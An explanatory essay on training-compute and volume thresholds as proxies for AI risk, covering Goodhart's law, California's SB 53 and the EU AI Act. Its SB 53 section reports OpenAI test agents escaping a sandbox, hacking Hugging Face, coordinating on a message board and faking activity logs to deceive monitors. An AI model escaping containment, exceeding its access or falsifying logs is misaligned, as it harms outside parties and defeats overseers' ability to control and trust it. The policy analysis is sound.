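# Compute and deployment volume as measures of AI safety, and how they fail

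## How a count of volume can part from risk

Governments, companies and researchers often describe the safety of artificial intelligence with counts, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, the share of a company's computers assigned to its safety researchers, the miles a driverless car has covered, or the number of people who use a chatbot. These volume measures are proxies for harm, which people cannot measure directly, or cannot measure cheaply or early enough. Regulation relies on such proxies, and there is nothing wrong with that in itself, but it becomes a problem when the count is no longer a reliable guide to the harm.

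### Operations and training compute

The volume measure that turns up most often in AI law is training compute. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts again and again as it works through data. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and a single arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations over the whole of training. (The operations a finished model uses when it answers or acts make up a separate total, its inference compute.)

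Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed, though the two are easy to confuse because chip makers advertise speeds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy roughly 530,000 chips for a week or about 10,000 for a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size would cost about $70 million, assuming rather optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and everything before and after the main run.

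Training compute is expected to track risk through a chain of three correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data; researchers call the regular form of this relation a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk, because people can misuse an able model for worse things and will rely on it more. None of these correlations is perfect, which is why Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". A chain of imperfect correlations weakens quickly. For example, if each of the three were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

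The last link is the weakest, because risk depends on how many people want to do harm and how capable they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack or a failure. All of these can change while the model and the number of operations used to train it stay the same.

### Volume times risk per unit

A little arithmetic makes the problem precise. Write V for the volume, p for the probability that one unit of it causes harm, and s for the severity of the harm when it comes. Expected harm is then

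H = V × p × s

The product p × s is the risk per unit. A volume measure includes V but not p or s, so it tracks H only while the risk per unit stays constant.

Suppose a company halves the number of times it runs its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Over the same period, it gives the agents more delicate work, and the chance of an incident triples.

| | Before | After |
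|---|---|---|
| Agent runs per month | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of an incident per run | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Cost of an incident | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected incidents per month | 10 | 15 |
| Expected harm per month | $2 million | $3 million |

Volume has fallen by half, but total harm has risen by half. In general, if volume is multiplied by v and risk per unit by r, harm is multiplied by v × r, so it rises whenever r is greater than 1/v. Doubling the risk per unit cancels a 50% cut in volume, and a tenfold rise cancels a 90% cut. Growth in volume does not necessarily increase harm either. If the company makes ten times as many runs at a twentieth of the risk per run, harm halves.

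Counting incidents instead of runs can also mislead. If the number of runs halves and the chance of an incident per run stays at 1 in 100,000, the company expects five incidents a month instead of ten. But if the cost of an incident also triples to $600,000, the expected harm rises from $2 million a month to $3 million.

In the formula, p × s is an average over units of volume that differ in risk, so it changes when the mix of units changes. If a company with a million runs drops half a million harmless ones, its volume halves and its average risk per run doubles, but the total risk stays the same. With training compute, no single operation hurts anyone, and the risk comes from the finished model and what people do with it. Expected harm can still be divided by the number of operations, but there is no reason to expect the result to stay constant as the total grows. Heim and Koessler note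 that ability can jump, or at least appear to, while loss improves gradually. They add that a more capable model may also be more accurate and harder to trick, which lowers some risks as others rise, and that in 2024 nobody had the data to say which effect was larger.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same difficulty in the 1970s. Early in the decade, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do it directly, so they began to set targets for the quantity of money. Money has several statistical definitions, and each country tended to choose the one that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He reviewed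 the British experience, which he found "troublesome and at times unhappy", in a paper he republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Somewhat to his surprise, the remark became known as Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Most people now know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is more memorable than Goodhart's but also more sweeping, since he said only that regularities *tend* to collapse.

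El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of pushing a measure further depends on how the gap between the goal and the measure is distributed, especially on how common very large gaps are. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal. In the strong form, which long tails make more likely, it harms the goal. For a volume measure, the weak form would be a safety budget that keeps growing without improving safety, and the strong form would be a limit on volume that drives people into riskier ways of working. Catastrophic harm from AI would lie far out in a tail, which is a reason to take the strong form seriously, but someone still has to estimate the distribution because the theorem does not supply it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can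 locate the breaking point in advance. They are writing about the objectives that developers train models on, so applying their argument to public rules is an analogy, though a plausible one.

### Four ways for the link to break

The standard classification comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G, can observe only a metric M, and permits whatever scores above some cut-off. (A compute limit permits what falls below the cut-off instead; the logic is the same.)

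The regressional variant requires only noise in the metric. If the metric M is the goal G plus a random error, the cases with the highest M usually have both a high G and a high error. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a case ten points above average on the metric will on average be only five points above average on the goal. The models with the most training compute will therefore include some whose developers wasted operations, and as a group they will be less exceptional in danger than in compute. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it is also the mildest variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone and recommends ordinary Bayesian statistics as the remedy, since anyone who knows how noisy the metric is can discount for the noise.

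Extremal failure happens outside the range in which people observed the relation. They may have fitted too simple a curve, or the process may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. For instance, an incident rate from ten-minute agent runs may be no guide to ten-day runs. *Embedded Agency* says this is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change is sharp and arrives with scale.

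In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills but forgets that many windmills together slow the wind. Similarly, a safety team's share of its company's compute may have long reflected how much research the team had to run. If the board doubles that share by decree, the amount of research may not increase.

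Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a developer who wants to avoid a reporting duty might stop the main training run just below the compute threshold, then recover the lost ability with refinements that use less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

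*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this scheme, arguing that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that the regressional variant does not feel like anything the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, because Goodhart was talking about pressure applied for control, and a noisy metric misleads even when nobody puts pressure on it.

### Gaming and drift

A coarser division, between gaming and drift, is more useful for judging a particular figure. In gaming, someone manipulates the figure, as when a developer splits a training run, a company relabels a budget, or an operator picks the easy miles. In drift, the link between the figure and risk changes although nobody games it. Better algorithms may get more ability out of the same number of operations, or users may start to give a system more serious work. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "Goodhart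 effect" for cases in which optimisation causes the link to collapse, so by their definition, people who cite Goodhart's law to explain drift are stretching it.

To tell drift from the effects of control, one can ask whether the link would have weakened even if no decision had depended on the figure. Goodhart's evidence allowed roughly this test. The oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed any relation between money and income, and they did disturb many, which was drift. But he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. This comparison is imperfect because the banks had picked whichever relation looked steadiest in past data, and such a relation will usually look less steady later through regression to the mean alone. His evidence suggests that control caused some of the breakdown,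 but doesn't show how much.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute and keeps the same algorithms gets a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. By contrast, a developer can depress a benchmark score and lose very little. They concede that the relationship between compute and risk drifts as algorithms improve, which they describe as "natural progress rather than active circumvention", and they expect the change to be gradual. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but there are also reasons to raise it: models above it may turn out to be harmless, and the falling price of computing brings small firms within reach of a rule meant for large ones.

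Gaming and drift need different remedies. Tighter definitions and audits reduce gaming but don't address drift, which requires regular revision, and revision alone leaves the loopholes open. The two problems can also reinforce each other. A strict limit on operations makes efficient algorithms more valuable, so it may speed up algorithmic progress that would have happened anyway.

### What the figure is for

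How much any of this matters depends on the job that people give the number. There are four common ones.

- A filter triggers scrutiny. Anyone above the line must notify an authority or run tests, and what the tests find decides the rest. The European Union's 10^25 line for AI models is mainly of this kind. So is its rule that an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it poses to society.
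- A cap is an amount that nobody may exceed.
- A spending target is an amount, or a share, that somebody promises to reach, such as a fifth of a company's compute for safety research.
- A track record uses volume as exposure, the denominator of an incident rate, as when a company divides crashes by miles driven.

Goodhart's law applies most strongly to the cap and the spending target, because there the count is the whole test. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. Under a binding cap that power is large and steady. A developer at the limit cannot use more operations and so has a strong reason to get more out of each one, which shifts effort to the terms of the harm equation that the cap leaves out. A spending target encourages spending on whatever is easiest to count. The authority may not object to such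 manipulation even when it notices, since Goodhart points out that those who set a target often want to show that it has been met.

When a compute threshold serves only as a first filter, developers have less to gain by staying under it. A developer that crosses it must do some paperwork and testing but can continue the project, and only developers close to the threshold have a reason to adjust. Mistakes also do less harm, since a harmless model that gets caught can be released from further requirements after evaluation. This is the core of Heim and Koessler's case. They want cruder proxies to trigger lighter duties and better proxies to trigger heavier ones, and they oppose using compute alone to decide which safeguards a developer must finally adopt, beyond a few precautions that it could later drop. For a first filter, they argue, a number that a developer can estimate before training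 and an outsider can check without seeing the model is more useful than a more accurate one that arrives late. Risk estimates and capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but for now they are too slow and too hard to produce at that stage.

The second stage of a filter can correct mistakes about models above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it never reaches that stage. Even a small shift from gaming or drift can put a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler propose adding criteria over time, with ability tests to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used.

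## California's 10^26 line and the Hugging Face incident

In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, making California the first American state to enact a law for the most advanced AI models. Training compute determines which models the law covers. It took effect on 1 January 2026. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. State officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

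People have offered two explanations for why the law didn't cover the incident. One is that the models were trained with too little compute for the law to apply to them. The other is that the law's definition of a reportable incident left out what the agents did, regardless of the models' size. These problems would need different fixes.

### Whom SB 53 covers and what they must report

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) and other material modifications. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations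 on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds 10^26 alone.

A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it becomes a large frontier developer and owes a good deal more. Most of the law's duties depend on both conditions, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. The National Law Review sets out who owes what:

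| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Every frontier developer |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Send the same office an assessment of the risk from using its own models, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |

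The 15 days shrink to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The compute line determines both whether a company is a frontier developer and which of its models can trigger an incident report. A large frontier developer with one model above the line and five below it must publish a framework, but it does not have to send the state a report about an accident with any of the five.

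The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. In three of them somebody or something must already have come to harm:

- a death or injury that follows from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the parameters that make it work
- a death or injury that follows from loss of control over a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

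The fourth kind, which does not require a victim, covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Legislators deliberately narrowed the bill to this scope. According to an analysis by California State Assembly staff, the bill's supporters changed it to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed foundation models below the compute threshold, which an earlier draft had included. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final text, the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations to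 the Legislature, so changing the line requires a new statute.

### The July incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, in a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to get information that would help them on the test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Neither account mentions a death or an injury.

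The public learned all of this from OpenAI and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave conditional access. According to Mission Local, the company let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A reporting duty might not have produced a better account, but the state would have had one without depending on the company's goodwill.

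On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. NPR's report, carried by KPBS as *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), quotes the state's allegation that the company had admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The alleged total is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has faced. The suit relies on California's general law of public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which depends on how many operations it took to train a model or how many people the model hurt. Neither NPR nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53.

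### Which part of the law left it out

Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "threshold". On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Anyone who knows SB 53 mainly for its 10^26 figure could think he meant compute. But a spokesperson for the same office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which refers to the kind of event. If officials had thought OpenAI's models were too small, they could have said so.

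On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), attributed the gap in reporting to the law's high bar for incidents, which it described as limited to deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".

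The order led to an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November with the advice of four outside experts. According to the L.A. Times in *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the report calls for wider disclosure rules covering loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack. CalMatters reported that it would also cut the reporting period for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations CalMatters listed include emergency shutdown powers, state licences for auditors and disclosure of the compute that companies use to automate AI development, but no change to the 10^26 line. The omission proves little, because a journalist chose the list from a long document. The recommendation on incidents is better evidence that the report leaves the line unchanged, because it fixes the definition of an incident but would not apply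 to models outside the law.

On the state's reading, the definition was probably enough to exclude the attack. We don't know whether the compute line would have excluded it too. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Engadget, 2026) reports that OpenAI has identified the models only as a combination of GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model", and outsiders can't get an operation count from either description.

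The state's reading is open to question because the incident may fit the fourth category, deception of the developer, which press summaries tend to omit. The agents falsified logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The test measured hacking, so OpenAI could not easily claim that it had designed the test to bring out deception. The remaining requirement is that the behaviour show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a break-in at one technology company does so. In his complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This is close to the statute's language, although the attorney general was making a different legal claim and is separate from the Office of Emergency Services. The Office of Emergency Services' published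 remarks do not explain why the fourth category did not apply.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, but it defined an incident more loosely, to include a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. If Wiener is right, the two bills would have treated the same models differently because of how they defined an incident. However, he had an interest in making the claim, since he was running for Congress partly on his AI record, and nobody can test it without knowing the models' compute totals.

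A report is required only if the model is above the compute line and the event meets the definition. The table shows how each possible amendment would have affected whether the July attack had to be reported, assuming the state's reading of the current definition is correct.

| Version of the law | Models under 10^26 | Models over 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | No report | No report |
| Compute line lowered to 10^25, same definition | No report | No report |
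| Loss-of-control events added, same compute line | No report | Report due |
| Both changes | Report due if the models exceed 10^25 | Report due |

Lowering the compute threshold alone would not have helped in this case. The wider definition would have worked only if the models were large enough. Until December, that seemed safe to assume of the leading laboratories' models.

### Frontier models below the line

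On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these were at the frontier. He did not give a total for any model or say how he had counted the operations.

McCandlish did not say how he counted the compute. If he included only the main training runs, some of the models could still be above California's line, because SB 53's total also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He also gave no totals, so readers cannot tell whether a model missed the line by a little or by a factor of eight. He is well placed to know the figures, but his statement helps Anthropic's campaign for a lower threshold, and outsiders cannot check it.

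If he is also right by California's method, a few Claude models could still be above the line, because he said only "most". One is enough to make a company with Anthropic's revenue a large frontier developer, which must publish a framework. The models below the line would still fall outside the incident rules. KPBS reports that Anthropic found its own systems had broken into places they should not have, and Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. The compute line could be a second reason the law did not cover them, but this again depends on totals that Anthropic has not published.

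The drafters had expected the threshold to cover too many models over time. Orrick describes the yearly review as an answer to "scope creep", the concern that cheaper computing and heavier investment would push more models over 10^26. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, estimates put few models above that line when the law passed. McCandlish's statement suggests that capable models can also fall below it, presumably because developers now get more ability out of each operation. Both can happen at once, since large, mediocre models may cross the line while efficient and more dangerous ones stay below it. A simple count of covered models would not reveal that problem.

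The Legislature foresaw part of this. In the act's findings, which ETO AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The findings do not mention large companies' frontier models that fall below the compute line.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that preceded SB 53, warned against relying on compute alone. It described compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", as quoted in a press account, *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. The experts also wanted to count early risk evaluations and evidence of a model's effects in use. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and added one for revenue, but it has no capability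 test that could cover a strong model below the compute threshold.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, had commented on the experts' work. It preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. But it argued that any threshold will become obsolete, so quick and regular updating should be a "core design consideration". A yearly recommendation to a legislature is a slow way to update one. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify*, by a Carnegie Endowment group that included Ziosi (2026), still listed which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

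### The dispute over a 10^25 line

Anthropic wants federal rules to start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for federal legislation in general by citing hazards such as biological attacks and loss of effective human control. The argument for the lower threshold comes from McCandlish's disclosure. If frontier models can take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a rule that starts at 10^26 will miss some of the models it is meant to cover.

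The argument is sound only if the models that the current threshold misses fall between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. That is likely for frontier models, though McCandlish's statement does not establish it. A lower threshold would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of that decline. An easy way to revise the threshold is therefore at least as important to Anthropic's proposal as the new number.

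David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10^25 line would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers. Richer companies could absorb those costs more easily, so the rule might protect the established laboratories from competition. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, in EconoTimes, puts leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line. By that estimate, the line would cover developers whose systems are far from the frontier.

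The figure of 10^27 is hard to reconcile with what McCandlish said four days later. Both could be true of different models, if the largest frontier systems take about 10^27 operations and some of Anthropic's reach similar ability with less than a tenth of that. In that case, the hundredfold gap overstates how far the proposed line is from the frontier, since a frontier model that took 8 × 10^25 operations is only eight times the line. Neither side has published a list of models that would settle the matter.

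Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations implies about $7 million for one of 10^25, if cost rises in proportion, and many more companies can afford the smaller run. If complying with the rules cost a hypothetical $1 million regardless of model size, it would add about 14% to the cost of the smaller run and 1.4% to the cost of the larger one. EconoTimes reports no estimate from Sacks, but any large fixed cost would be proportionally heavier for small developers. The size of that burden depends on what the rules require. Publishing a short report on a model costs little, but paying outside auditors at every stage of development may be expensive.

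A revenue condition would meet most of this objection. If federal law applied California's $500 million line to every costly duty, a start-up could train a model with 10^25 operations and owe little or nothing. Copying SB 53 exactly would exempt start-ups from somewhat less, since smaller frontier developers in California still owe transparency and incident reports. These are the cheaper duties, though, and developers file incident reports only after an incident. A small firm with a large parent would also still bear some burden, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

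Once a revenue condition protects small firms, there is less reason to keep the compute line high. A high line would then only spare large companies the paperwork on their weaker models, which they can best afford. This supports Anthropic's position, although Sacks's complaint that the rules would reach less capable systems would still apply to large companies' minor models. The lower line would also bring in some of Anthropic's own models, which makes it harder to see the proposal purely as a way to hinder rivals, even if Anthropic can pay for compliance more easily than most companies.

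The protection that a revenue threshold gives small developers can weaken safety, because revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet would be exempt, and so might a developer that makes a powerful model free to download. One remedy is to consider spending as well as revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, reserves its full licensing scheme for companies above very high thresholds for both revenue and AI spending, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. A spending test would cover the well-funded laboratory, but a small team that trains a dangerous model cheaply would fall below both thresholds.

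## The European Union's 10^25 line and how training compute is counted

European law already includes the 10^25 line that Anthropic wants in American federal law. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of tasks. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces these rules and, since 2 August 2026, has been able to fine developers who break them.

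A developer whose model carries systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders. Unlike California's law, the European classification does not depend on the developer's revenue. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk.

### The presumption and the ways around it

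The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Article 51 classifies a model by whether it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, explain that a provider (roughly, the developer that puts the model on the market) must estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the total, since later training can still push the model over the threshold.

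The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must prove, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they address. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments and end only if it accepts them.

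The threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations, but the Commission says that the ability that counts as "most advanced" will rise over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have been at the frontier in 2024 and be ordinary two years later. The presumption applies to it in both years, but the provider has a good case for being released from it only in the second. If the threshold stays there, more and more providers will have to notify the Commission and then argue that their models are not among the most advanced.

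The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision. The first three, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and training compute. The other four are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, its reach in the European market, and its number of registered end-users. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

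So one remedy for a poor volume measure relies partly on another such measure. A model that ten thousand firms use to tidy their emails would meet the reach criterion, while a model that a few laboratories use to design proteins would not. Still, reach is only one of seven criteria, and there is a reason to include it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, points to harms such as bias, which become a problem for society when very many people use the same model.

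### What goes into the total

The Act refers to "cumulative" compute without listing what to add up. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and what to exclude.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All training that adjusts the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Tests that only diagnose the model, such as safety evaluations |
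| Generating private synthetic data (training material that a model produces), including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger parent model from which the new model learns by distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
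| | Experiments that help only through what researchers learn from them |

Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic may make training faster and cheaper but does not lower the total.

Including fine-tuning was a contested choice. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long main run on a large body of data. Their reasons were that scaling laws describe pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, with 14% the largest normal case they knew of. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and one other colleague, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended instead counting everything that directly updates the parameters,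 with specific exclusions. In the meantime, the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

### Two models from 2024

Providers may estimate the total in any way that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

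C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute total, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that peak they achieve. The Commission's guidelines apply the formula to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 operations. At a utilisation of 35%, it would be 30% lower.

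The other method starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that it had trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

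6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European line. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December of the same year. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

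This is a third of the European line and less than a tenth of Llama's total. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 does not, so someone who put all 671 billion of its parameters into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was well above the line. With only the active parameters, the formula gives a fair approximation of the compute used.

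This calculation needs a parameter count and a token count, which are harder to get for models newer than these two. Erben and colleagues note that, of the reasoning-model developers they considered, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Sam McCandlish gave only an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and a European regulator can't tell from that whether a particular model took 8 × 10^24 operations or 8 × 10^25.

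The 30% margin would not have mattered for either 2024 model, but it matters for models close to the line. A provider that honestly estimates 9.9 × 10^24 might have used as much as 1.29 × 10^25. The Commission lets providers choose one estimate, but Erben and colleagues want them to report both, since a large gap would suggest a mistake or a false declaration.

### Who answers for a modified model

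Many companies train somebody else's model further. The Commission did not want each of them to take on a provider's duties, so it set an indicative test. Under this test, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original total, the test becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

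The one-third test is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more operations than training a small one. An absolute threshold would cover modest changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones. But a third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore spend 1.2 × 10^25 operations on modifying Llama, more than the 10^25 that puts a new model over the systemic-risk line, without becoming a provider under this test.

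The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and calls it forward-looking. Typical fine-tuning uses around 1% of pre-training compute, far below a third. DeepSeek's further training of R1 was unusually heavy, at 20% of the total compute, but that is only 25% of the compute used before it, so it would not have qualified even if another company had done it. Yet on Heim and Koessler's figures, refinements after pre-training can improve a model far more than their share of the compute suggests, so the compute used for a modification can be a poor guide to how much it changed what the model can do.

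### How a total can come out lower

Several of these rules let a developer report less compute than went into a model. Distillation is probably the most important case. A large parent model produces answers or other signals, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. The smaller model can gain some of the parent's ability with much less compute.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B as the parent model to generate two trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text uses only the first two of the six operations per parameter, so this takes 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The developer then trains a new 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, which takes another 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

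| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Writing the synthetic data | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Training the new model | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Total under the guidelines | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Total if the parent's training counted too | 4.6 × 10^25 |

The new model stays below 10^25, although its training drew on a model trained with nearly four times that much compute. If the developer published the synthetic data, the compute used to generate it would not count either, and the total would fall to 6.3 × 10^24.

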